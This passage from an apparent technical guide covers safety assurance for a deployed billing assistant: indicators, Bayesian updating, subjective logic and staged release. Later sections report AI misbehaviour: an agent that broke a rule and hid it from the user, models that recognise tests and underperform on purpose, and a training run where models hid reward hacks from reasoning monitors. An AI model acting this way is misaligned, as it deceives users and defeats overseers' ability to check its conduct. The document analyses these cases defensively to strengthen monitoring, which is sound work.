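The company could recheck batches of grading in the same way. If 48 of 50 batches still met the standard three months after the graders' last training, but only 44 of 50 did after six, a company with a 95% target would retrain its graders every three months. The estimate is rough with so few batches, so the company should keep recording results and adjust the interval as they accumulate.

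## Updating confidence from monitoring data

The billing company rechecks its graders every few months, but it also gets weekly counts of disputes, hand-overs, complaints and failures in live conversations. Before it uses these counts to update its confidence, the company has to decide which claim each one is relevant to, what value would be evidence against that claim, and how much its confidence should then change.

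### What makes a measurement a safety performance indicator

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to monitor their safety arguments with safety performance indicators, such as the billing company's 10% limit on disputes. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains why an indicator needs a threshold and a claim as well as a measured quantity. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it is only an ordinary performance measure if no safety claim depends on it. Whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors catch, so developers need a threshold to interpret the miss rate.

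Under the standard's definition, a breach shows that the claim is false, so the billing company has to attach each indicator to a claim that a breach would falsify. Sub-claim 1 can still be true when disputes pass 10% of conversations, but the breach does falsify the narrower claim that the test conversations have the same mix as current ones. A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

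Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators give warning before it does. UL 4600 doesn't allow a developer to rely on lagging ones alone. It also recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later showed, and adjusting the leading ones accordingly. The billing company might use these four:

| Indicator | Claim that a breach would falsify | Type |
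|---|---|---|
| Serious failures among graded live conversations | Sub-claim 1, the limit of 1 in 1,000 | Lagging |
| Confirmed leaks of private data to attackers | Sub-claim 3, resistance to attackers | Lagging |
| Disputes as a share of conversations | The tests have the same mix as current use | Leading |
| Draft replies in which the privacy filter blocks private data | The assistant rarely drafts such replies | Leading |

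One confirmed leak falsifies sub-claim 3, which allows none, but sub-claim 1 allows a few serious failures, so a single one doesn't falsify it. The 2021 article gives the example of a fleet of cars with a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident could be within that budget or the start of a trend, and telling which requires the record of the whole fleet.

The records also need enough detail to interpret a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log shows only that it failed four times in 50,000 decisions, an assessor can't tell how many of those failures allowed a dangerous manoeuvre. They found that even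 a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They recommend recording the software version, the conditions and the inputs for each decision, so that someone can later work out what the right decision was. For the billing assistant, this means keeping its draft reply whenever it hands a conversation to staff, so that reviewers can check whether the hand-over prevented a mistake.

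### Choosing the window and the threshold

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third part, the exposure, to the quantity and the threshold. The exposure is the period or number of uses over which to measure. Suppose the billing company grades 1,000 live conversations a month. The table shows how often different rules would raise an alarm at the assistant's original rate of 3.2 serious failures per 10,000 conversations, and at the rate of 11 per 10,000 that followed the price rise.

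| Conversations in the window | Failures that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 3.2 per 10,000 | Chance of an alarm at 11 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 27% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 7% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 4% | 92% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it takes ten months to fill its window. The first alerts the company within a month, but it also raises three or four false alarms a year. No threshold on 1,000 conversations is both quick and accurate, which is a good reason to track leading indicators such as disputes, since the company can detect a doubling of those in a week.

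Monitoring can also use more than one level of alarm. Diemert replaces the single threshold with categories such as OK, warning and danger. In one of his examples, a weighted count of near misses over 30 days is a warning if it is above zero and a danger if it is above nine. The billing company could treat one serious failure in a month as a warning and have someone read the conversation, then impose a restriction if failures reach the danger level of seven in 10,000.

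A manager can easily set a threshold for the wrong reasons, for example by choosing a level that last year's data never reached or by raising it after the third alert in a month. The company can make this harder by recording how it derived each threshold from the claim and requiring someone outside the team to approve any change. UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version that produced it, so that a monitoring window doesn't mix results from two models unnoticed.

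### Updating a risk estimate with counts

A breach shows that something is wrong but not how much the risk has grown. Denney and Pai estimate the growth with a risk model, a diagram of how an initial problem could lead to an accident and which safeguards could prevent it. They use tests before release to estimate the probability of each problem and the success rate of each safeguard. They then update these estimates with counts from operation, using Bayes' rule, and recalculate the chance of an accident. The risk ratio is the new chance divided by the approved one.

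The method is designed to catch what aviation engineers call practical drift, in which staff relax a safeguard to save time, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed version becomes normal. Each step looks harmless because accidents were rare to begin with.

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway or runway using a camera and a neural network. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One safeguard disconnects the neural network when it can't be trusted, for instance because something has obscured the runway markings. This safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). They set the safeguard's threshold at two failures in ten taxi operations on a wet runway at dusk.

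The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that planes clear the runway sooner. In the next ten operations, the safeguard fails four times by its original standard. Denney and Pai insist on counting failures by that standard. If the operator redefined failure to match the relaxed rule, the data would no longer show the drift.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
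| Safeguard's success rate | 24 in 32 (75%) | 30 in 42 (71%) |
| Chance that the markings are obscured | 10 in 200 (5%) | 14 in 210 (6.7%) |
| Chance of running off the runway, per operation | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The risk ratio is 1.49. The accident is still in the "low" risk category, which the example treats as approved, so the change may be acceptable even though the indicator has passed its threshold. The operator then also delays the emergency braking. This raises the chance of an accident to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved figure and above the accepted level, although no aircraft has yet left the runway.

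A manager can act on this result because it shows which relaxed safeguard added the risk. The numbers are invented to illustrate the method, but they also show some of its weaknesses. For example, a safeguard that performed exactly as well as in the tests would exceed the threshold of two failures in ten nearly half the time, so this indicator would produce many false alarms.

The example also counts every operation without a recorded failure as a success for the safeguard, even if the safeguard wasn't needed. The update assumes that the markings were obscured in four of the ten operations. These must be the four in which the safeguard failed, so it failed every time it was needed. Leaving out the other six operations gives a success rate of 24 in 36, or 67%.

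Most importantly, the calculation combines results from the relaxed safeguard with tests of the original one. Suppose the billing company's privacy filter missed 2 of 100 planted leaks before release and, after engineers loosened it, missed 5 of the next 50. Combining the counts gives a miss rate of 4.7%, or 2.3 times the approved rate of 2%. But only the last 50 trials tested the loosened filter, and it missed 10% of those leaks, five times the approved rate.

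Denney and Pai also acknowledge that their software passes only the average of each estimate through the model, so the final figure comes without a margin of error, and that the assumption of independent trials needs rechecking as data accumulate. They think a risk ratio is easier to defend than an absolute probability when accidents are very rare. That seems right, since some errors in the model affect both risks in the ratio and partly cancel out.

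### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A success rate of 50% could come from 500 successes in 1,000 trials, or from an assessor who has no data and guesses. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic, a form of reasoning that keeps these cases apart. Each claim has an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

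The 2 is the prior weight, which determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. With no data, the opinion is (0, 0, 1), while 500 successes and 500 failures give almost exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0). An assessor turns an opinion into a single probability by adding half of the uncertainty to the belief. The result is $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$, the mean of the Beta distribution that the assessor gets by starting with $a=b=1$.

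They apply this to a program that detects traffic cones, part of a driving system for motorway construction sites. For each camera frame, they divide the number of cones missed by the number of cones present. If the program misses half or more, the frame violates the indicator. They group the frames into windows of ten:

| Window of ten frames | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
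| No violation | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| One violation | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Two operators then combine the window with the existing opinion about the claim. The first, cumulative fusion, accumulates evidence. For two opinions $A$ and $B$, it gives

$$b=\frac{b_A u_B+b_B u_A}{u_A+u_B-u_A u_B},\qquad u=\frac{u_A u_B}{u_A+u_B-u_A u_B}$$

Jøsang (2007) explains in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* that this formula is equivalent to Bayes' rule, although it looks different. The formula adds up the successes and failures behind the two opinions, so two clean windows give (0.91, 0, 0.09), the same as one window of 20 clean frames.

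The method departs from Bayesian updating in its second operator, the refuting challenger. This operator comes from an earlier paper on doubts in safety arguments, *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). After a violation, it moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to how strongly the data in the window indicate a violation, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the share moved equals the window's disbelief, one violation in ten frames moves 8.3% of the belief.

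### The cone-detection experiment

Before the simulated drives, the program had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas turn these counts into belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then added some uncertainty by hand because they didn't fully trust the test data, and ran the program in a driving simulator that records every cone's true position.

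In one drive, the program missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell immediately, then recovered slowly over later windows without violations. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. On a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night drive left more uncertainty because it provided fewer frames.

The method therefore behaves as its designers intended. They didn't test whether a fall in belief predicts more missed cones later or whether the rule gives better warning than a Bayesian update.

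The choice of indicator also makes the results hard to interpret. A program that missed four of every ten cones in each frame would never violate the indicator, even though it missed cones about nine times as often as in the tests. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so driving along a road without cones raises confidence in cone detection. The update also mixes units, because it adds counts of frames from the windows to a starting opinion based on counts of cones.

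### The case for leaving Bayes' rule

Herd and Heinemann want violations to affect confidence immediately and a lack of violations to build it only gradually. They object to adding counts because this usually increases confidence, and can do so even when a window contains a violation. Suppose a claim rests on 8 successes and 2 failures, so belief is 0.67. Adding a window with 9 successes and 1 failure raises belief to 0.77, despite the new failure.

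The rule only partly prevents this. If it transfers 8.3% of the belief, the final figure is 0.71, which is still higher than before the violation.

The penalty is severe when the earlier record is long. Using the cone counts without the added uncertainty, one violation cuts belief from 0.956 to 0.876, whereas updating by adding counts would hardly have changed it. The penalty is equivalent to recording 195 of the detected cones as missed. With ten times as many cones in the record, that number would be about 1,950, so a single violation reclassifies more detections when a system has more evidence behind it.

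The errors also build up. Suppose a system violates its indicator in exactly one frame in every 1,000, and an assessor starts with no evidence and applies the rule after each window:

| Frames | Violations | Bayesian estimate of the share of frames without a violation | Belief under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.11 |

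Belief falls towards zero even though the system hasn't changed, because each penalty removes a fixed share of all past successes, while each clean window adds only ten successes. Belief is then no longer a probability that anyone can check against a failure rate. An assessor who sees 0.11 can't tell whether the system has become dangerous or has just been running for a long time.

The complaint that Bayesian updating reacts slowly also comes partly from watching the wrong number. With a lot of data, the estimated failure rate moves slowly, as it should, but the probability that a claim about the rate is true can move much faster. For example, after 106 misses in 2,440, starting from $a=b=1$, the probability that the program misses at most 5% of cones is about 0.93. Ten more misses in a row raise the estimated miss rate only from 4.4% to 4.8%, but they lower that probability to about 0.71.

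Conservative Bayesian inference can lower confidence even more sharply. With Zhao and colleagues' method, one serious failure cut confidence in the billing assistant's limit from 0.984 to 0.44 without an added penalty.

Herd and Heinemann are right that a company should respond promptly to a violation, but it can do so without changing how it calculates confidence. It can make a rule that a violation restricts the system immediately, and calculate the confidence figure separately using Bayes' rule. The restriction can then be as cautious as the company likes without making the figure meaningless. Subjective logic remains useful for showing managers how much of an opinion rests on evidence, provided they use only the first operator.

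### Dependent windows and double counting

Herd and Heinemann assume that windows don't overlap and are independent, and they leave relaxing that assumption to future work. Overlap is easy to avoid. If the windows moved forward one frame at a time, a single violation would appear in ten of them, and ten successive penalties of 8.3% would remove 58% of the belief.

Independence is harder to ensure, because ten consecutive camera frames may show the same cones from almost the same position. If those frames count as only one observation, a clean window should produce the opinion (0.33, 0, 0.67), not (0.83, 0, 0.17). Successive windows can also be similar, for example when a car drives through several minutes of heavy rain.

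In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended their earlier model of clustered failures and found that a clean run can sometimes support less confidence than a run with a few failures. This is probably because scattered failures are evidence against clustering, while a clean run could mean that the first cluster hasn't arrived yet. They also found that assuming independence is sometimes still conservative, so an assessor has to check the assumption's effect in each case.

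As with the release tests, the billing company should choose the conversations it grades at random, this time from the whole month. It should also record the cause of each failure. Five failures caused by one wrong price in a document give the same monthly rate as five with separate causes, but the company can stop them from recurring by correcting that document.

Counting the same evidence twice also creates unearned confidence. Jøsang reserves cumulative fusion for observers who watched different periods. Opinions from observers who watched the same period should be averaged. Suppose two graders each read the same ten conversations and find no failure. Cumulative fusion gives (0.91, 0, 0.09), as if they had read 20, while averaging correctly leaves the opinion at (0.83, 0, 0.17). It is tempting to misuse cumulative fusion because, as *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) notes, uncertainty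 shrinks towards zero as more opinions are fused, whether or not they add new evidence. That paper also uses an operator that increases the uncertainty of an opinion from an unreliable source, which would suit a grader who often disagrees with the experts.

Leading and lagging indicators can overlap too. If the assistant misquotes a bill and the customer complains, the same conversation may appear in both the graded sample and the complaint count. Herd and Heinemann suggest giving the two kinds of indicator separate sub-claims under a shared parent, but do not specify how to correct for the overlap.

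Counting mistakes are easier to reverse under Bayes' rule. Jøsang derives an operator that removes one source from a combined opinion, which amounts to subtracting its counts. If the billing company finds that it entered a batch of 200 graded conversations twice, it can subtract the extra 200. Subtraction no longer works after a refuting challenger has acted, because the size of the penalty depended on everything in the record at the time. The company would have to recalculate from the stored windows.

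### Indicators that check other indicators

All of these calculations depend on having chosen the right things to measure. Ratiu and colleagues treat that choice as another claim that could be false, and propose eight further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to test it. These are five of them, applied to the billing assistant:

| Pattern in the records | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs and no lower-level indicator gave warning | The leading indicators miss something | A customer sees a neighbour's bill in a week when every reading was normal |
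| An indicator is breached again before staff have explained the last breach | The team can't keep up and needs an emergency measure | Three alerts about wrong prices are waiting for review |
| Staff can't find a cause | The logs lack detail | Nobody kept the draft replies |
| Breaches continue after a fix | The fix didn't work | Wrong prices return a week after someone corrected the documents |
| Breaches continue under a restriction | The restriction is too weak | Disputes still reach the assistant after the company excluded them |

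The second pattern is especially useful because it needs no new measurements, only the dates on which staff opened and closed each alert. It would also show when a company has good indicators but too few people to act on them.

The first pattern is the most direct test of whether the leading indicators work, but it appears only after someone has been harmed, and the evidence accumulates slowly. If the billing assistant caused four serious incidents in a year and the leading indicators gave warning of three, the share of incidents they can predict in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. Ratiu and colleagues describe their list as incomplete and have not yet validated it in practice.

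An indicator can also stay within its limits because the company is collecting too little data. Suppose two graders leave and the company grades 100 live conversations a month instead of 1,000. At 11 serious failures per 10,000 conversations, the chance of finding at least one in a month falls from 67% to 10%, so most months show no serious failures. The company should set a minimum number of conversations to grade each month, and treat a month below that minimum as missing evidence instead of a good result.

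## What evidence from operation can and cannot restore

New evidence restores confidence in a claim only if it bears on the reason confidence fell. A company can grade many conversations every month and still learn nothing about that reason. This is easy to forget after a few months without trouble, because they feel reassuring whatever the original problem was.

One way to check whether evidence is relevant is to ask how likely it would be if the doubt were justified. Suppose researchers publish a trick that gets private data out of assistants like the billing company's in half of all attempts. Over the next ten weeks, the assistant has 10,000 ordinary conversations, nobody tries the trick, and no data leaks. The company would see the same record whether or not the trick works on this assistant, so the record isn't evidence about the trick. The company learns much more if testers who know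 the trick try it 59 times and fail every time. Even a trick that works in 5% of attempts would have less than a 5% chance of failing 59 times in a row.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

The table applies this rule to five ways in which the billing company could lose confidence.

| Why confidence fell | What restores it | What looks relevant but isn't |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Experts grade a random sample of the new users' conversations | More clean conversations with the old users |
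| New version | Tests built from recent customer questions, then a staged release | A higher score on general-knowledge tests |
| New attack | Testers try the new technique and variations on it | Ordinary use without a leak, or another round of the old attacks |
| Broken filter | A repair, planted leaks to test it, and a review of everything that passed while it was broken | A fall in the number of leaks the filter blocks |
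| Discredited test | A new test without the flaw, built from real traffic | A better score on the old test |

Expert grading is the most direct remedy for new users, but serious failures are so rare that experts would spend nearly all their time reading good answers. A language model can screen the answers first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran automated graders on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and warned that many of the problems the graders flagged were probably false alarms. This is almost unavoidable when failures are rare. At the billing assistant's original rate of 3.2 serious failures per 10,000 conversations, 50,000 conversations would contain 16. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations would flag about 14 real failures and 500 false ones.

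Experts would then need to read about 514 conversations instead of 50,000. Without their check, the company would overestimate its assistant's failure rate by a factor of 32. The conversations they don't read would contain only one or two failures, too few to find by random sampling, so the company should measure what the grader misses by testing it on conversations with known failures.

A broken filter is dangerous because its records look better when it stops working. Suppose the privacy filter normally blocks about ten drafts a month, and a software update disables it on 1 June. The June report shows no blocked drafts, which a manager could take as good news. If engineers repair the filter on 1 July and it then catches all 59 planted leaks, the company has good evidence about July. It still has to search June's 4,000 or so conversations for the ten or so drafts that may have reached customers.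 If it finds one, later evidence cannot make the claim about June true.

When a test loses credibility, the company has to find out what was wrong with it before choosing a new one. For example, the supplier may have trained the model on the company's test questions. Running the same test again would then show only that the model can reproduce the answers. Questions that customers asked after the model's training ended are a better test.

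These pairings come from reasoning about each loss, because there is little research on how to keep evidence valid after release. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers about validating AI agents according to each paper's main subject, with 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time. They call for developers to refresh their evidence after deployment, but their survey doesn't assess how well any method works.

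### Staged release

Tests built from real traffic are a good start for a new version, but OpenAI's replayed ChatGPT conversations showed that a live service can still behave differently from its test set-up. In a staged release, the company gives version 2 a small share of conversations and increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

Sending only a small share of conversations to version 2 limits harm because failures take time to come to light. Suppose version 2 fails seriously in 1 of every 100 conversations, and the company learns of each failure two weeks later. If version 2 handles all 1,000 conversations a week, about 20 more serious failures will happen before the company hears of the first. If it handles only 5% of them, about one more will. But evidence about version 2 will also accumulate 20 times more slowly.

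Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how quickly the stages can grow. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence justifies a little use, and safe use justifies more confidence and a larger stage. Their main method is for events that should never happen. It could apply to the risk of one customer opening another's account, but not to the billing assistant's serious failures, which occur a few times in every 10,000 conversations. The database blocks access to other customers' accounts whatever the assistant writes, and the company might be 80% sure that its access rules have no gap.

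Call that starting belief $P$. If there is a gap, let $y$ be the chance that it would have stayed hidden in all the conversations so far. The chance that it also stays hidden in $k$ times as many new conversations is $y^k$. After a clean record, the probability that the next stage is clean too is

$$R=\frac{P+(1-P)\,y^{\,k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,y}$$

Nobody knows $y$, so the method uses the value that makes $R$ lowest. When $P$ is 0.8 and $k$ is 3, that value is about 0.6, and $R$ is about 0.90. A company that wants 90% confidence in each new stage can therefore make it three times as large as everything before it:

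| Stage | Conversations in this stage | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 48,000 | 64,000 |

If the company wanted 95% confidence, each stage could be only about 85% as large as the total before it.

The first stage has no operating record to support it. The company is only 80% sure that the access rules have no gap, so the chance of a breach in stage 1 could be as high as 20%. The method can't reduce that risk, so the company has to keep the stage small enough for the risk to be acceptable.

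Growth also uses up a system's confidence horizon faster. Bishop and colleagues use this term for the amount of future operation that a clean record supports. In one example, five self-driving vehicles work on a restricted site for two years without a mishap. With a starting belief of 92%, this record supports 95% confidence in 600 more vehicle-months, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months will last only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. A company that suddenly opens its assistant to everyone will likewise reach the limit of what its record supports much sooner.

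### What a staged release assumes

The arithmetic works only if the system and its use stay the same between stages. If engineers rewrite the access rules after stage 2, the 4,000 clean conversations can't count in full towards stage 3 unless the company shows that the new rules are no worse. Early users also have to resemble later ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. The billing company would make the same mistake if it began with its own staff, who know how bills work and rarely dispute them.

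A clean record also adds less when the company predicts further ahead. The company needs a starting belief of 82% to be 95% confident that the record will stay clean over as much use again as the system has already had. It needs a starting belief of about 95% to be equally confident about 100 times as much use, so the record adds almost nothing.

Because the method starts from the belief that the system may never fail, a single mishap removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but a problem later, because even an acceptable system will eventually fail if its failure rate is above zero. A car that meets a limit of one serious accident in 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of having one in the first 10 million. The method can't be used to distinguish that car from a worse one that was lucky for a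 while, and Bishop and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving vehicles, makes a more basic objection, that relying on mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even if the developer starts by believing that the system is probably perfect. Gradual releases of software updates have the same problem. The possible 20% risk in stage 1 makes this objection serious, especially when a mishap could kill someone.

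The talk proposes building up the safety case instead of the mileage. The billing company could do this by listing the doubts it must settle at each stage. For example, stage 2 might have to include 200 conversations with customers who have several accounts, where a gap in the access rules is most likely to appear. The company would not begin stage 3 until it had checked those conversations, however long stage 2 had run without trouble. Conversation counts would limit how fast the release could grow, but they wouldn't be enough to justify the next stage.

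### Quiet operation and rare catastrophes

Under the rule for failure-free testing, supporting a limit of 1 failure in a million conversations requires about three million conversations without a failure. At 1,000 a week, the billing company would need nearly 58 years. Strigini (2021) cites a similar calculation for self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation. They calculated that showing the cars match human drivers' rate of fatal accidents would require 275 million miles, which would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

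A shorter record has very little effect. Suppose the company doesn't know whether a catastrophic leak happens once in a million conversations or once in 100,000. The chance of no such leak in a year of about 50,000 conversations is 95% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. A year without one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only about 1.6. If the company began with even odds, it would end the year 61% sure of the lower rate.

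Near misses, which Herd and colleagues list among the evidence for safety claims, can provide more information. Private data leaks in a reply only if the assistant drafts a reply containing it and the filter misses it. The filter's records show about ten such drafts in 4,000 conversations, or 1 in 400. If the filter misses at most 1 in 2,500 of these drafts, data leaks in at most about 1 in a million conversations. The company can test the filter's miss rate with about 7,500 planted leaks, which software can generate in a copy of the service.

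This shortcut avoids the need for three million conversations by assuming that the planted leaks are as hard to catch as real ones. If the assistant sometimes writes an account number out in words and none of the planted leaks do, the filter could catch every planted leak and still miss real ones. The filter's records would also leave out those drafts. The company therefore needs to search a sample of unblocked replies for forms of private data that its test didn't include, and add any it finds to the test. Reviewing incidents at other companies would also help, because those companies may have seen a kind of leak that the billing company hasn't.

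### Failures that nobody records

A record without failures is good evidence only if the company would have noticed failures. Even when the company notices a failure, it may not record enough detail to show what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad calculated how this missing detail affects the recovery of confidence, using the example of a car's safety monitor. If there were no failures, confidence recovered equally whether or not the records would have distinguished needless stops from dangerous manoeuvres that the monitor allowed.

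In one example, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed once. An analysis that took account of the kind of mistake required about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the original confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that ignored it. If the assessor thought it possible that a good monitor would never make that kind of mistake, no number of later successes was enough.

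The billing company could make the same mistake if its log listed every incident only as a "serious failure". Staff might then wait for enough clean conversations to make up for a leak of private data to an attacker, even though conversations with ordinary customers provide no evidence about sub-claim 3.

Salako and Muhammad assume that the assessor knows about every failure and mention uncertain counts only as a further problem. But an unnoticed failure goes into the record as a success. If graders and complaints reveal only one serious failure in five, 3,000 conversations without a recorded failure support a limit of about 5 in 1,000, not 1 in 1,000. The company would need about 15,000 such conversations to support the original limit, and it would first need a good estimate of the share of failures it misses.

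An AI agent can make its own failures harder to notice. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, a data science website. When a tool returned an unexpected response, the agent broke an explicit rule in its instructions, although its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the rule and a way to comply. It then hid the violation from the user, so a log of its final answers would have recorded a success. This single case from a forum post doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it shows why reviewers need the tool records as well as the answers.

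### When a model recognises a test

The reasoning in that case also covered what evaluators could observe. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during tests than in use, which would make its test results misleading. Developers have begun to consider this in their safety arguments. Anthropic (2025) asked in a pilot risk report whether deception could distort its evidence, and discussed its model's limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

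An argument that a model isn't good enough at recognising tests becomes weaker as models improve. It therefore belongs on the list of dependencies, and the model's ability to recognise tests needs to be measured again for each new version.

When the doubt is whether a model behaves better in tests it recognises, 300 live conversations can be more useful than thousands of tests. Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations but recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in tests will be 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests would estimate that 0.1% more precisely but get no closer to the true rate of 1%. If experts graded 300 real conversations chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance that the sample contained at least one failure.

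The company has to choose which live conversations to grade after they have ended, so that nothing in them could reveal that they would be graded. It can then compare their failure rate with the rate in tests on the same kinds of question. If the live rate is clearly higher, the assistant may be behaving better when it recognizes a test, but differences in tools, documents or customers could also explain the gap. To distinguish these explanations, the company could replay the same questions in a copy of the live service, first exactly as customers asked them and then with obvious signs of a test, such as an invented customer called Test User. If the assistant performs better with those signs, its scores on the company's ordinary tests deserve less weight.

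Rare harms are harder to check, because the company can't wait for customers to suffer them. It can make its tests more realistic, but an unusual request may still look like a test to the AI. Operation without incidents doesn't settle the question either if the dangerous situation hasn't come up yet. In that case, the safety argument should record the remaining doubt as unresolved.

### When the monitor stops working

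Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows how this monitoring can fail. Google had a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning.

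Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. Over training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, and a simple example shows how they fit together. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the signs in its solutions:

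| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 10% fewer |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | 26% more |

A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement, while one who counted the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen a small one. Both would have been wrong, and running either monitor for longer would only have made them more confident in their mistake.

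Google compared this run with a similar one in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 hides shortcuts. Google uses the example to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

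New outside knowledge can also weaken the evidence from a monitor. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A company that relied on reading the model's reasoning should reconsider its old monitoring results. A clean reasoning record is weaker evidence when the model could have hidden something, though the ability doesn't prove that it did.

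To restore confidence in a monitor, the company has to check it against something the model's reasoning can't influence. In Google's run, that was the solutions themselves. For the billing assistant, it could be the database's log of every account the assistant opened, or staff records of every conversation it handed over. If the assistant reports 40 hand-overs in a week and staff received 35, someone should find out what happened to the other five customers.

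A report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, makes this a general principle. According to the report, monitoring and drift detection for AI agents must run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reporting. Agents can change as they accumulate memories and outside information, even if nobody updates the model, and an agent that has drifted may not report the change accurately.

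A monitor that runs separately from the assistant isn't always independent of it. If the billing company checked the assistant with a second copy of the same model, both copies might get the same price wrong. A different model might still miss the same failures if it were given the same incorrect policy document. The company should therefore slip known failures into the monitor's workload every month. If the monitor misses one it used to catch, the company can no longer rely on the monitor's clean results since the last successful check, and experts need to grade a sample of the conversations from that period.

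## Acting on a fall in confidence: one assistant followed for a year

The billing company needs to decide before release what it will do if its confidence falls, because after release someone will always have a reason to keep the assistant running. Its rules for this apply to sub-claim 1, that no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a serious failure. Confidence here means the probability that the sub-claim is true, which the company calculates using conservative Bayesian inference.

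| Confidence in sub-claim 1 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | Full release |
| From 0.90 up to 0.95 | Limited release: the version gets 10% of conversations, and experts grade all of them |
| Below 0.90 | Withdraw the version or roll back to an earlier one |

A confirmed leak of private data to an attacker falsifies sub-claim 3, so the company withdraws the assistant at once, however confident the company is in sub-claim 1.

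### Where the levels come from

The levels should depend on what the two possible mistakes cost. If the company keeps running an assistant that breaks the limit, the harm costs $H$. If it withdraws an assistant that meets the limit, the interruption costs $I$. With confidence $C$, running the assistant is cheaper on average when $(1-C)H$ is less than $C\,I$, which means when

$$C>\frac{H}{H+I}$$

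Suppose staff would cost £20,000 a month to handle the assistant's 4,000 conversations, and a serious failure costs £1,800 on average. The company fears an assistant that breaks the limit might fail in one conversation in 40, or 100 times a month. These failures would cost £180,000 a month, and the formula gives a level of 0.90.

If the company instead assumed that a bad assistant would only just break the limit, it would expect four failures a month, costing £7,200, and the level would be 0.26. This assumption, which the two-point calculation uses, is wrong for setting levels because an assistant that fails often does far more damage.

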